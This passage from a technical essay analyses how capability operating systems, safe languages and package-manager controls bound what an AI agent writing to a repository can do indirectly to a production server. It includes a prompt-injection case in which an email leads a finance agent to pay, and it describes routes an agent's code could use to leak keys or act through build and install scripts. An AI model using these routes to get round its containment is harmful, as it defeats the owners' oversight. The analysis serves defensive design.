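If the list of loaders and endowments is complete, the final set contains every capability that the agent's code could gain by being loaded. This set is more useful than the topology-only bound on authority because it relies on runners to hand out only the endowments they are supposed to. It does not cover programs that read R and act on the contents without loading them, so their behaviour needs separate analysis.

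### Three policies for K

The argument limits the agent to what the endowment adds, but does not make the endowment small. The runner's owner could adopt any of these policies:

| Policy | Agent's authority over P |
|---|---|
| Everything the runner starts gets K | Everything K permits |
| Only a step whose code the agent cannot write gets K | Whatever that step does in response to the agent's output |
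| Loaded code gets no more than its author held | None by way of loaded code |

Under the first policy, every premise can be true and the agent can still replace everything on P, because the endowment lists K and the loader supplies it. A narrower key would help, such as one that allows changes to only one site on the server, but moving the runner to KeyKOS would not help by itself. Since K is a string of characters, a script with a network connection can also send it elsewhere, where it will work until someone cancels it. If a kernel kept the reference out of the program's memory, the script could not leak it as text, but it could still misuse it while running.

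The second policy splits the runner's work into two steps. A build step runs the agent's script without K to produce a set of files. A deployment step, whose code the agent cannot change, then uses K to copy the files to P. Capability systems handle arrangements like this well. Shapiro (2006), in *fork, trivial confinement, constructor*, gives the example of a text editor that holds a directory of constructors. Each constructor contains access that the editor lacks, and the editor can start these programs but can't acquire their access.

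Shapiro adds the condition that the editor must not be able to inspect the storage it supplies for the new programs, because it could then fetch their capabilities from it. Similarly, if a build step shares a disk or memory with the deployment step, the agent's script might find K there. The script might also alter the deployment code, so "code the agent cannot write" has to include every library and plug-in that the deployment step loads.

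The protection this gives depends on what the files are. If they are plain text, the agent controls the words on the site. Often they are a program, which P will run to answer visitors. P is then a loader as well, and the agent's authority includes whatever P gives that program, which may include access to the customer database. The policy still keeps the agent from doing anything else K permits, such as shutting down the server or changing other sites on it. But the endowment on P needs the same scrutiny as the one on the runner.

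The third policy gives the script only the agent's own access to R, so running it adds nothing. It resembles Lampson's transitivity rule, under which any untrusted program that a confined program calls must also be confined, except that here the connection is a file instead of a call. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar limit for agents that act on behalf of a chain of people and programs. The agent's effective authority is the intersection of what the members of the chain hold. Treating the agent and the runner as such a chain gives:

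{R} ∩ {R, K} = {R}

The drawback is that the agent's work never reaches P unless someone who holds K reviews the change and takes it over, or the runner has a rule for when to make an exception. The runner also has to track who wrote each file, including files that a build step generated from the agent's, and integrity labels can do this. Capability systems don't impose this policy on their own. Shapiro's editor, for example, is useful because it can start programs with more access than it has.

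*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends a looser version, in which a downstream agent or worker gets no more permission than the principal (the person or institution the agent works for) intentionally granted. If a user who holds K asks an agent to update the site, this rule could allow the agent's script to use K, whereas the stricter policy would not. Whether it does depends on what the user meant to grant. The paper suggests translating the request into an explicit policy that people can review, and says that detecting ambiguity in that translation still needs research.

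### A runner outside the discipline

Suppose the agent runs on a capability system, but the runner is an ordinary Linux machine. The owner may intend the script to have only K, or no key at all, but the script can open any file available to the runner's account, including credentials for unrelated jobs. The third premise is therefore false, and the conclusion no longer follows.

The argument still holds if the endowment includes everything the account can reach, but that list is long and someone has to keep it up to date. A better repair is to start each script in a new virtual machine. If the hardware meets Popek and Goldberg's condition, the program that creates virtual machines acts as a loader on a larger scale, and the endowment consists of the disks, network connections, and credentials the owner attaches. The script may have full control of the Unix system inside, but that system should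 contain nothing worth taking. This works only as long as nobody attaches an extra disk or password for convenience.

The agent's owner may have no way to check any of this. Miller notes that when machines communicate over a network, each has to treat all the others as uncontrolled subjects. A remote machine can report that it has an isolating loader, but its users must decide whether to trust the report. Cryptography can protect the messages between the machines but can't show what the remote machine does with them.

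### Settings that work without a loader

Now suppose the runner never executes anything from R. It reads a setting that names a directory on P, then uses K to copy the new page there. If the agent changes the setting, the runner overwrites a different directory. The third premise doesn't cover this case, because the runner has loaded no code and created no endowment.

This is the same problem as Hardy's compiler, except that the name is in a file instead of a command. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) formally defines a program as a confused deputy whenever it exercises a right because of a request from someone who lacks that right.

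The overwritten directory meets this definition if the setting counts as a request. So does a runner that only copies the agent's text to one fixed page, as its owner intended. The agent cannot write to the page, but the runner can, and it does so because of what the agent wrote. The definition seems too broad to be much use here, since it covers nearly any service that does something for a client with less access. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing which uses of K the owner meant the agent to control.

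The capability fix is to restrict the setting to a short table of directories that the owner supplies, so that the runner no longer uses all of its access to look up whatever name the agent chose. The agent can still choose the wrong directory from the table.

Once settings can express conditions and commands, the program that reads them is an interpreter and therefore a loader, whatever its documentation calls it. When it is unclear whether a program loads the files it reads, it is safe to assume that it does and that it gives them all of its own authority. The argument then holds again, but with a much larger bound.

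Prompt injection makes that assumption hard to avoid when the reader is another AI agent. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the task to a finance agent without mentioning that its own permission was read-only, and the finance agent's payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can check who called it, but it can't detect that an email prompted the call. No one loaded any code, and there was no settings file to inspect. If a second agent reads R, that agent's whole set of tools should probably count as the endowment of every file in R.

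### A person who runs the file

A developer might download the agent's change and run its tests on a laptop. Miller's model treats a user, together with a shell and a collection of references, as one more subject, so the same argument applies. The developer calls the loader and supplies the endowment. On an ordinary laptop, that endowment is everything the developer's account can access, including K if the developer keeps a copy. A capability system would let the developer run the tests with access only to the project's files.

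The EROS check would help little here. It detects whether a program comes with access of its own, such as a hidden channel back to its author. The agent's script is only data, so it comes with none. The danger comes from the access the developer adds, and a developer in a hurry may grant whatever makes the tests pass.

People also act on text without running anything. The agent could leave a note in R asking the developer to change a setting on P, and the developer might do it. Nobody can analyse a person's behaviour the way they might analyse a short program, so the safe bound on the agent's indirect actions is everything that person can do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* applies its rule on delegation to human workers hired through a marketplace as well as to agents. The rule can limit the access these workers receive for a task, but not the access they already had.

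## What capability operating systems guarantee

The argument about P relies on an operating system that limits the agent to its capabilities and a loader that adds no capabilities to the agent's endowment. Engineers have built such systems since the 1970s and proved theorems about some of them. Two questions matter here for each system: whether whoever starts a program controls everything it can access, and what happens when a program with little access passes data to one with more access, which then acts on the data.

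The best of these systems do very well on the first point and offer much less on the second. They can guarantee that the data travelled along a permitted route, but what happens next depends on the stronger program.

### KeyKOS and the far side of a hole

In KeyKOS, Tymshare's capability system, a new program starts with only the keys that its creator installed, and a call passes on only the keys in its message. Rajunas and colleagues add that a program receiving a call can't tell who called it and has no authority over the caller. An agent on KeyKOS could therefore call the runner repeatedly without acquiring K, unless the runner sent it in a reply.

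KeyKOS can also put a program in a compartment, so that the program and everything it creates can affect the outside only through an approved set of holes. A hole is a key that permits more than reading an outside object, so the agent's key to write R would be one. Rajunas and colleagues note that the code a hole leads to must be trusted because it is outside the compartment, so in the example the runner must be trusted.

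KeyKOS has no security labels on its objects. Its designers argued that users of a capability system have to trust the connections between programs, and can use those connections to label output correctly. This works well for keeping two groups of programs apart, but it does not distinguish a good deployment script from a bad one, because both reach the runner through the same connection.

In 1986 the security of the system depended on 25,000 lines of kernel code and another 25,000 lines outside the kernel. A call between programs took about 200 machine instructions, which Rajunas and colleagues considered few for a complete change of code, memory and access rights. They had built only a prototype of a database that would record who was connected to what for an administrator to review. They also acknowledged that the system had some covert channels. A program could time how long a shared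 page took to load, or notice that a shared service was busy.

### EROS and the confinement theorem

Heiser (2002), in lecture notes on operating systems, describes EROS as a redesign of KeyKOS. EROS's "weak" capabilities serve the same purpose as KeyKOS's sensory keys, so a program given a weak capability to the top of a large structure can read the whole structure but cannot change any of it.

EROS creates programs through constructors, which can tell a user in advance whether a new program would be confined. Shapiro and Weber proved that this mechanism works in *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (2000). In simplified notation, let:

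- Init be the capabilities that the new program starts with
- RO be the capabilities that are read-only, along with everything one can fetch through them
- Req be the capabilities that the requester supplies
- Out be the outside objects that the program can affect
- Reach(Req) be the objects that a program can affect by starting from Req, including through other programs

The guarantee is then:

Init ⊆ RO ∪ Req ⟹ Out ⊆ Reach(Req)

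If everything the developer built into the program is harmless, the program can affect anything outside itself only through what the requester gave it.

Under the theorem's rules, memory that the program can only read counts as harmless, but memory that it can write to and shares with its developer does not. Brunswick (2005), in a mailing-list thread on confinement, quotes Shapiro as explaining that EROS does not generally count a capability for sending messages as read-only. A hidden message channel to the developer is therefore not harmless either.

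The guarantee has several other conditions:

- The program must have exclusive use of its own storage. Shapiro (2005), in the same thread, says that EROS authenticates the source of that storage every time it creates a process, since a program can't guarantee anything about its behaviour if others can alter its memory.
- The test covers only the capabilities that the program starts with. The requester can send it more later.
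- The theorem leaves out covert channels. Shapiro concedes that a system can't absolutely confine data for this reason, but maintains that it can confine authority. A program can't send a capability through a covert channel. It can use the capability on an outsider's behalf, but only until someone stops the program.

Shapiro reports a formal proof of the algorithm and a "fairly serious" effort to check the real code against the model. The link between model and code is weaker than in the later work on seL4, which points out that the EROS proof used a simpler abstraction with no formal connection to the code.

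In practice, the EROS shell runs the check all the time, but most other programs don't. Shapiro considers this sufficient because the test is transitive, so the shell's check covers an entire program. Nearly all EROS programs are confined. Shapiro thinks the main benefit is that programmers who have to design for confinement divide their programs more sensibly. The overhead seems low. *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel* puts the supervisor code at under 64 kilobytes, and Shapiro says process creation in EROS is significantly faster than the usual Unix method, but he gives no measurements.

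For the agent, Req contains the capability to write R. Since the runner reads R and writes to P, P is in Reach(Req), and the theorem allows the agent to change it. Shapiro and Brunswick disagreed over a similar point about constructors. Shapiro wrote that a constructor has no privilege beyond the capabilities it holds. Brunswick objected that it builds a program with capabilities that the client lacks, so the client gets a service with more privilege than its own, as with Unix's set-user-ID bit. Both are right, because the constructor breaks no rule but the client still gains some influence, which depends on how the new program behaves.

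Shapiro also claims that in such a system it is almost impossible to store a virus for later use. This is plausible for installed programs, because nobody can add capabilities to a sealed constructor and an ordinary program has no access to other programs' code. But it is not true of R if the runner executes R's contents, because the agent's job is to write to R.

### The seL4 theorems

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that provides only a few basic services, such as threads, memory and messages, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. A thread can use a capability only if it is in the thread's own capability space, a set of tables in protected memory that its creator fills. The creator therefore controls the endowment, as in KeyKOS and EROS.

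*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves two properties of the seL4 kernel. Integrity limits what a program can change, and authority confinement limits how access can spread. A running system may contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, so the theorems use a simplified description called a policy. It gives every object and thread a label, such as "agent", and lists the permitted access as triples. For example, (agent, Write, R) means anything labelled "agent" may write to anything labelled "R". The kinds of access are Receive, Send, Reset, Grant, Write, Read and Everything. Grant lets a program send capabilities with its messages, and Everything means complete control.

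A state s refines a policy p if p is well-formed and lists every access that exists in s. This includes access that comes from memory mappings, interrupts and half-finished messages as well as from capabilities. Suppose a single call to the kernel takes the system from s to s′. If s refines p, the kernel's known invariants hold in s, and the policy's subject is the label of the running thread, then:

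- integrity(p, s, s′), meaning that every change between s and s′ is one that p allows the subject to make
- s′ refines p, meaning that access has not spread beyond p

The first result is the integrity theorem, and the second is authority confinement. Integrity is transitive, so it extends from one call to any sequence of calls under the same policy and subject. The proof covers the kernel's C code as well as a model of it, because an earlier proof showed that the code behaves as the model does.

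### What the seL4 policy has to satisfy

The theorems hold only for policies that are well-formed for their subject u:

1. If (u, Everything, y) ∈ p, then y = u.
2. (u, a, u) ∈ p for every kind of access a.
3. If (x, Grant, e) ∈ p and (y, Receive, e) ∈ p, then x and y have Everything over each other.
4. If an interrupt can send to e, then (u, Send, e) ∈ p.

The first condition forbids a subject from completely controlling another component, because it could then make that component act for it. The second lets a subject do anything to itself. Under the third, two programs that can pass capabilities to each other have to share a label, so the theorems don't guarantee any separation between them. The fourth is needed because an interrupt can arrive while any thread is running, and the proof attributes the resulting message to that thread.

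Components share memory through Write or Read access to the memory's label. Typically one component writes to the memory and any number read it. Messages go through endpoints, each of which normally has one sender and one receiver. A subject with Send access may change the registers and message buffer of a receiver waiting at the endpoint, but only by completing the message. The theorem does not restrict what the message contains or what the receiver does next.

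Integrity concerns only changes, so a program could satisfy it while leaking everything it can read. A later proof, *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, addresses leaks through anything the kernel stores. It covers 8,830 lines of C and requires limits on how interrupts reach programs and on which kernel features partitions can use with each other. It also assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. The proof would help keep secrets from the agent, but it would help less with P, because the policy has to let information pass from the agent to the runner for the agent's work to go live.

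The integrity and confinement proofs took about ten person-months and 10,500 lines of proof script. Sewell and colleagues had twice failed to prove that seL4 directly follows the take-grant model, because one seL4 call does several take-grant steps at once. They didn't have to change the kernel for the final proof, although earlier work had led to the removal of some capability rights that made little sense. They also found that a shortcut for calling a server gives the client so much control over the server that the two have to share a label, so programs that distrust each other can't use the shortcut.

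### A script that satisfies the theorem

Imagine the whole example on one seL4 machine, with this policy:

- (agent, Write, R)
- (runner, Read, R)
- (runner, Write, P)

While the agent runs, it is the subject and can change itself and R, but not P. Later the runner becomes the subject, reads R and changes P, as its own policy entry allows. Both theorems hold at every step, even if the agent's script replaces everything on P. Sewell and colleagues also proved a version for a set of subjects, but for the set {agent, runner} it permits changes to P. The theorem works as intended here, because it limits what each program changes directly, and the agent never changes P directly.

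The runner could start the script without access to P. But the program that sets up a new component completely controls it, so a policy that gives the runner and the script separate labels breaks the first condition when the runner is the subject. If they share a label, the theorems no longer guarantee that the script can't use the runner's access to P. Either way, somebody has to check the runner by means other than the theorems.

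This problem arises in Sewell and colleagues' own example, a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different levels of secrecy. A large, untrusted copy of Linux does the routing. When the user switches networks, a small program called the router manager destroys that copy, starts a fresh one and connects it to the other network. The router manager has access to both networks, and their policy for the device is not well-formed when the router manager is the subject. The integrity theorem therefore limits the Linux router and the other components but not the router manager, whose code the designers have to examine separately.

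A runner that builds the agent's files without K and deploys them with K could follow the same plan, with a small manager controlling K. Because of the kernel proof, nobody has to examine the scripts or the copy of Linux they run on to know that neither can write to P directly. Someone still has to examine the manager's code.

### Fuchsia's empty processes

Google's Fuchsia, a more recent operating system, applies capability discipline to every program. According to Fuchsia's *Sandboxing*, a new process can't access any kernel object, allocate memory or even execute code. Fuchsia's *Software isolation model* explains that the process relies on its creator for a set of handles, which are references to kernel objects. A system service called the Launcher starts a process from a program file and those handles.

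Some of a process's handles are directories. Together, these directories form its namespace, the only place it can look up names. There is no global file system. Most software comes as components, which must declare the capabilities they use and those they offer to others. By default, each component can access only the files in its own package.

These declarations would make a path from the agent to the runner easier to find than on most systems. But they list which services a component uses, not what those services do with a request. If a deployment component accepts a script and runs it with K, a declaration that the agent uses this component is accurate but doesn't show how much the agent can do through it.

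### Capabilities added to Unix

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) extends FreeBSD, a free version of Unix, to let individual programs opt in to capability discipline. A process that enters capability mode can no longer open files by their global names, make new network connections by address or refer to other processes by number. It can still use the files it already has open and any that other processes pass to it. Any process it starts is also in capability mode, and neither can leave it.

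Open files on Unix carry more rights than they seem to. A program that opens a file only for reading, for example, can still change who else may access it. Capsicum wraps each open file in a capability that lists which of about 60 possible rights the program has, and the kernel checks the list at every use. A capability for a directory gives access to everything below it. Capsicum refuses any path containing ".." ("go up one level"), because two cooperating sandboxes could otherwise rearrange the directories during a lookup and escape.

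How well Capsicum controls the endowment depends on how the sandbox starts. A program that switches itself into capability mode keeps all its memory and open files. Watson and colleagues changed two lines of tcpdump, which displays network traffic, to make it interpret that traffic in capability mode. The changed program could still read whatever the user typed at the terminal until they added a few more lines. Their library, libcapsicum, instead starts a new process, closes every file the program has not explicitly passed on, and clears the memory.

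Watson and colleagues adapted four programs:

| Program | Code changed | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| tcpdump | 2 lines, or about 10 with narrower rights | Not noticeable |
| dhclient (obtains a network address) | 2 lines | Not noticeable |
| gzip (compresses files) | 409 lines, about 16% of the program | 2.37 milliseconds per run |
| Chromium (web browser) | About 100 lines | Not reported |

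An operation on a wrapped file took about 0.06 microseconds longer than on an ordinary one. Creating a sandbox, exchanging one message with it and closing it took 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 0.8 milliseconds for starting an ordinary process. For gzip, the total times were within 5% of each other once files reached about 512 kilobytes.

The small number for Chromium somewhat understates the difficulty, because its developers had already done the hard part, which is dividing the program into separate processes. The sandboxed gzip at first ran faster than the original, which surprised Watson and colleagues until they found that the user's chosen compression level never reached the sandbox. They consider the difficulty of programming this way the largest problem with Capsicum and similar approaches.

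### Where the discipline stops

Some of Chromium's sandboxes also depended heavily on a more privileged helper. On Windows, the sandbox took 22,350 lines of code, mostly to forward blocked requests to a trusted process that decided which to allow. One of the Linux sandboxes used a trusted thread for the same purpose, and its default rules let the sandboxed code read any file. Capsicum reduces the need for such helpers because a program can pass an open file into the sandbox for the code there to use directly.

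Indirect access is sometimes better. The sandboxed part of dhclient could write anything to the file that records its network leases. Watson and colleagues suggest having it send messages to a helper instead, which could enforce a fixed format. Giving the agent a forwarder that accepts page text but not scripts applies the same idea.

Capability mode passes from a process to the processes it starts, but not to the files it writes. If an agent in capability mode saves a build script and an ordinary program later runs it, the script runs with the full access of that program's account. Capsicum prevents a sandboxed process from gaining privilege by running a set-user-ID program, but this rule does not apply when a program outside the sandbox runs a file that the process wrote.

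The difference between a hybrid and a complete capability system therefore matters more for indirect actions than for direct ones. Both can stop the agent from opening a connection to P. In a complete system, only programs with a capability to R can read it, so an analyst can trace those capabilities to list every possible runner that needs checking. On FreeBSD, any process outside capability mode might read R if its account has permission, including a scheduled job or an editor that nobody thought of as a runner. Neither kind of system makes a runner treat the file safely.

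### Capabilities in the processor

CHERI builds capabilities into the hardware. On an ordinary processor, a program refers to memory by a number, and a faulty program can calculate the wrong one. On a CHERI processor, the program uses a capability, which specifies a range of memory and what the program may do there. The hardware keeps a hidden mark on each capability and removes the mark if a program overwrites the capability with ordinary data. Several components can therefore share one process while each has access only to its own part of the memory. The design extends existing processors so that conventional software can move to it gradually.

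*Verified security properties for the capability-enhanced CHERI-MIPS architecture* proves that CHERI can isolate one component from the rest of a system in a simple case. The proof uses a full specification of the processor's instructions, detailed enough to boot an operating system. The specification describes instructions running one after another, so the proof doesn't cover several processor cores running at once.

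CHERI controls access to memory. The operating system still decides which files and network connections a new program gets, and an ordinary Unix grants these according to the user account the program runs under. CHERI could therefore stop the agent's code from reading K out of another component's memory, but it could not stop a component that holds K from reading a script in R and carrying out its instructions.

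Researchers working on a related problem have proposed adding enclaves to CHERI-style machines, which may eventually help the agent's owner find out what the runner is. An enclave is an isolated component that can prove its identity to components that don't trust it, including those on other machines. The owner could then verify that a known program will read R, but this is useful only if someone has already examined what that program does with the file.

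### Use today

Complete capability systems remain uncommon. Watson and colleagues reviewed the field in 2010 and found that operating-system capabilities had not spread widely and that vendors had largely chosen conventional kernels for speed. FreeBSD has since adopted Capsicum, and Google has shipped Fuchsia on its smart displays. The Morello program produced a prototype CHERI processor and development board, based on a design by Arm, as a step towards industrial use.

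The seL4 proofs are still actively maintained. The *Access Control Proof*, the part of the repository that contains the integrity theorem, includes changes from May 2025. The seL4 white paper describes seL4 as the only operating system that is both capability-based and formally verified. It also describes the kernel as the only one with a complete analysis of its worst-case running time, which matters for machines that must respond by a deadline.

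The untrusted programs in these proofs and measurements were ones like the Linux router, Chromium's page renderer and gzip, and none was an AI agent. An agent could take the router's place without any change to the seL4 proofs, because they hold regardless of what the confined program does. Its tools would be harder to accommodate, because a coding agent needs a shell, compilers and package installers, most of which rely on ambient authority. Even tcpdump could no longer look up network names in capability mode, because the library it used didn't open its settings file until the first lookup.

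## What capability-safe languages guarantee

An operating system confines whole processes, so once it lets a program open a file, all the code in that program has the same access. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) gives the example of a spreadsheet whose square-root function overwrites the user's document, which an ordinary system would not prevent. A capability-safe language applies capability discipline between objects within a process, so the square-root function receives a number, returns a number and can affect nothing else.

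A capability-safe language can tightly limit what an artifact can do if the language's own loader starts it. But much of what an agent writes runs before the loader does, in installers, build tools and compilers that usually give it the developer's full access.

### What Joe-E removes from Java

A Java program consists of objects, which hold data and offer methods, the operations that other objects can request. Java has part of what a capability language needs, because code cannot turn a number into a reference and an object can declare some of its data private. *Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) adds the rest with a short list of restrictions. Every Joe-E program is also a valid Java program, and a verifier checks each source file against the restrictions without changing it, so programmers can keep their usual compiler and tools.

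| Java feature | What it would allow | Joe-E's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Native methods, which run machine code | Forging references, or anything else the process can do | Programs cannot define them |
| Reflection, which lets code inspect objects | Reading another object's private data | Only a safe part is available |
| Static fields, which belong to no single object | Sharing a capability with all the code in the program | They may hold only data that can never change |
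| Exceptions, which report a failure to the caller | Carrying a capability to a caller who should not have it | They may hold only data that can never change |
| Finalizers, which run when Java discards an object | Rescuing an object that failed its own checks | Programs cannot define them |
| Handlers that run after a severe error | Using an object left half-updated | Programs cannot include them |
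| Library calls that reach files or the network | Ambient authority | Only approved calls are available |

Capability-safe languages let a reviewer check a security property by reading a small part of the program. Suppose a log object keeps its text private and has one method, which adds an entry. In Joe-E, reading the log's class is enough to establish that no other code can delete entries. In plain Java, reflection could expose the private text, so the reviewer would have to read the whole application to rule that out.

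The rule about exceptions is less obvious. Suppose Bob holds a capability that Alice lacks. Alice calls Bob, who lends the capability to Chuck for part of the job. If Chuck throws an exception that contains the capability and Bob does not catch it, Java passes the exception to Alice. She then has the capability, though nobody reading Bob's code would see the leak.

Joe-E does not limit computation. Untrusted code can still use up memory or run forever, so a script that receives no capabilities could hold up a deployment.

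### Running the agent's code next to the key

Mettler and colleagues describe an image viewer that accepts plug-ins from strangers. Each plug-in has one method, which takes the bytes of an image file and returns a bitmap. The viewer requires the plug-in to be immutable, meaning that neither it nor anything it refers to can change. A malicious plug-in can return the wrong picture, but it can't open a file, contact anyone or keep data from one image while it decodes the next.

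Suppose that the runner is a Joe-E program and loads a page formatter from R in the same way. The formatter takes the text of a page and returns the finished page, which the runner copies to a fixed place on P. The agent may write any formatter. The formatter runs in the same process as K, but it can affect only the contents of that page. This design gives the smallest bound on P of those considered so far for running an agent's code, and a reader can work out the bound from a single method declaration.

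However, the runner must reject code that hasn't passed the check, and the check must happen in the runner or in another place that the agent can't edit. The Joe-E verifier checks only packages that are labelled as Joe-E in the source, and an agent that can write to R can leave the label out. If the runner loads the file anyway, the formatter is unrestricted Java and can take K.

### Taming the library

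The last row of the table requires the most work. Java's standard library lets any code open any file by name, so each of these calls is a magic name, a source of access that no caller granted. Joe-E's designers reviewed the library and approved only the calls that respect capability discipline, a process they call taming.

Small details can defeat this guarantee. A reference to a file should give access to that file alone, but Java's file objects have a method that returns the parent directory. A program could call it repeatedly to climb from one harmless file to the whole disk, so Joe-E excludes the method. Another call opens a named file inside a given directory, but if the directory is an empty value, Java searches from the top of the disk. Programs need this call, so the Joe-E library provides a version that first checks for the empty value.

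The designers of E, the language in Miller's thesis, also used Java's library. According to Mettler and colleagues, a security review found that the designers had accidentally approved a number of methods that broke capability discipline. David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed the DarpaBrowser, a browser the designers had built in E, and reported in 2002. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, sponsored the review, as Miller acknowledges.

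Wagner later helped design Joe-E. Its designers approved a library method only after checking it and left it out when unsure, but they concede that they too may have missed something, and they call taming a substantial weakness of the approach. They also wrote more than 300 tests, with several for each language rule. These tests would probably not reveal an approved method with an unexpected power. One such method would undo the bound on the page formatter, because any Joe-E program could call it.

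### Desktops, servers and an operating system

CapDesk, also written in E, is a desktop that gives programs access through the user's ordinary actions. When a user double-clicks a document, the program that opens it receives that document and no others. This protection covers only programs written in E for CapDesk. CapDesk holds all of the user's authority, so a flaw in it exposes everything the user can access. Any program the user starts outside CapDesk creates the same exposure.

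Polaris, a prototype from HP Labs, did something similar for existing Windows programs by running each one in a separate account with almost no access. Miller and colleagues report that its users regularly left macros enabled, even though these small programs inside documents are a common way for viruses to spread. The example shows that the contents of an artifact, here a document with a macro, determine little about what it can do. When someone opens the document through Polaris, the macro can reach little beyond the document itself. When a colleague opens the same document on an ordinary desktop, the macro can reach everything in that colleague's account.

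The DarpaBrowser ran under CapDesk and could use a renderer, the component that draws web pages, even if the renderer was malicious. Miller and colleagues call it a proof of concept, not yet a practical browser. In Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview*, a developer of Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, doubts that the aim is worthwhile. He says that limiting the damage a compromised renderer can do to an honest page makes the trusted component as complex as the renderer. The objection also applies to deployment, because a forwarder that had to decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is harmless would be much harder to check than the runner it protects.

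Joe-E's largest test was Waterken, a web server that runs, in a single process, applications from people who distrust each other. It has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of plain Java. The Java part can bypass all of Joe-E's rules, so it needs the same review as any other Java program. The team also converted an HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines. They did not find the restrictions a serious problem in their own programs, but they were experts and expect other programmers to need training. They don't recommend converting existing software, since most of it would fail the verifier.

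Midori, an experimental operating system at Microsoft, applied the idea to the whole machine. Duffy (2015), in *Objects as Secure Capabilities*, recalls that the language forbade mutable global variables and that programs had no global way to open a file or even read the time. A program that needed the time had to ask for a clock. Each program listed the capabilities it wanted in a manifest, and the system decided which to supply when the program started. Programmers took a while to adjust, and they tended to collect capabilities into "big bags" and pass them around whole, which brings back much of the excess access the design was meant to remove.

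The Midori team set up a few decoy machines for attackers, and as far as Duffy knows, nobody broke into them. He does not treat this as proof and says the team never got to test the model at scale. Microsoft never released Midori, and E and Joe-E remained research languages. All three are therefore much better evidence that skilled teams could build substantial programs this way than that those programs would have withstood determined attackers.

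### JavaScript and WebAssembly

Hardened JavaScript, also known as SES, is one of two later designs that have reached ordinary users. It restricts JavaScript, the language of web pages. In ordinary JavaScript, one package can alter built-in objects that all the others rely on, such as the one that provides lists. Hardened JavaScript freezes these objects. It also runs code in compartments, and the program that creates a compartment chooses which global names the code inside can use.

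LavaMoat uses Hardened JavaScript to isolate an application's packages from one another. A policy file lists which parts of the platform each package may use, such as the network or the page on screen. A date-formatting package with access to neither could not send data anywhere, even if its author turned hostile. MetaMask uses LavaMoat in its cryptocurrency wallet, where a stolen key can let an attacker take a user's money.

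LavaMoat can generate the policy file from the code, so developers don't have to write one by hand for hundreds of packages. But if an agent edits the code and a developer then regenerates the policy and accepts it without reading it, the new policy may grant whatever access the agent's code uses.

WebAssembly is a compact program format that many languages can compile to. A WebAssembly module can compute and use its own memory, but it can affect the outside world only by calling functions that its host supplies when loading it. These functions are the module's endowment in the sense used here. WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, standardises the functions for files, clocks and network connections. Its file handling follows Capsicum's. The host opens certain directories in advance, and the module can look up names only inside them. WASI is in commercial use, for example at Fastly, which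 runs its customers' WebAssembly programs on servers around the world.

WebAssembly isolates modules, so unlike Joe-E it does not usually protect objects within the same program from one another. But it can confine code written in languages such as C, which a verifier like Joe-E's would reject. For the agent's script, WASI would satisfy the third premise of the argument, that the loaded program has only the access listed in its endowment. A runner could still give every module access to the whole disk, including any file that holds K.

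### Code that runs before the loader

All of these guarantees begin when the language's loader starts the program. Before that, a developer or build service has to fetch the program's dependencies (the packages it relies on), compile the code and perhaps generate some of it, and these steps also run code.

npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, is the best-documented case. A package may include install scripts, which for most of npm's history ran as soon as anyone installed the package. They are ordinary programs and run with the access of whoever typed the command. GitHub, which owns npm, called them the "single largest code-execution surface" in the npm world, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). The scripts come from every package in the tree, including those that the developer's chosen packages bring with them.

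LavaMoat's policy file can't restrict an install script, because the compartments that enforce the policy don't exist when the script runs. Socket, which has a commercial interest because it sells protection against malicious packages, reported in 2026 that almost every worm and credential stealer to reach npm since late 2025 had run during installation, before any of the application's code loaded. This suggests that attackers have little need to break a language's rules when they can run code before those rules apply.

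Compilers have the same gap. In Rust, a package can include a build script, which the build tool compiles and runs before it compiles the package itself. Rust also has procedural macros, which run inside the compiler and generate code for it to compile. Both normally have the developer's access to files and the network. Java compilers can run similar programs, called annotation processors. An agent that edits one of these programs can therefore act on the developer's machine during the build, even if the finished program will run under strict confinement. If the build service holds K at that point, the agent can reach P without running the finished program.

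### Approving install scripts

Package managers have begun to close the gap in npm, mostly with lists of approved packages. LavaMoat's *Protect dependency installation process with allow-scripts* describes a separate tool that runs install scripts only for packages marked "true" in a list. Yarn's *@lavamoat/allow-scripts* shows about 523,500 downloads of the tool but doesn't give the period. The package manager pnpm stopped running dependencies' scripts by default in January 2025, according to a 2026 blog post by Robert. Deno, another system for running JavaScript, also runs these scripts only for listed packages, according to its *npm lifecycle scripts tutorial*.

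npm followed in July 2026 with version 12, announced in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). It skips a dependency's install scripts unless the project has approved them. Approvals apply by default to the version that the developer reviewed, so a later release needs a new one. The npm documentation also describes an option that approves every waiting package at once, which a hurried developer may well use.

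The change had to cover more than scripts. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm would compile a package that contained a certain build description, even if the package had no install script. Version 12 blocks that too. It also stops fetching dependencies from Git repositories unless the user allows it, because the settings file in such a dependency could change which program npm ran as Git, even when the user had switched install scripts off. LavaMoat warns that a package can also get its code run by declaring a command with the same name as a program the developer already uses. Its protection against this is still experimental.

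These lists help against a hostile package author. They do much less about an agent that can write to R, for two reasons:

- npm keeps its approvals in `package.json`, a file in the project. An agent that can edit this file can add a dependency and approve its scripts in the same change.
- Version 12 blocks only the scripts of dependencies. Robert notes that the project's own scripts still run, and those are the ones an agent working on the project can write directly.

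A reviewer who reads every change to `package.json` could catch the first of these. The second is harder to catch, because editing the project's scripts is often part of the agent's job.

The lists also don't restrict which files or addresses a script may use. They record only whether it may run, so an approved script has the same access that every script had before. In the terms used for P, the lists reduce the number of programs that the installer loads but don't change each program's endowment.

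### Bringing the build under the same rules

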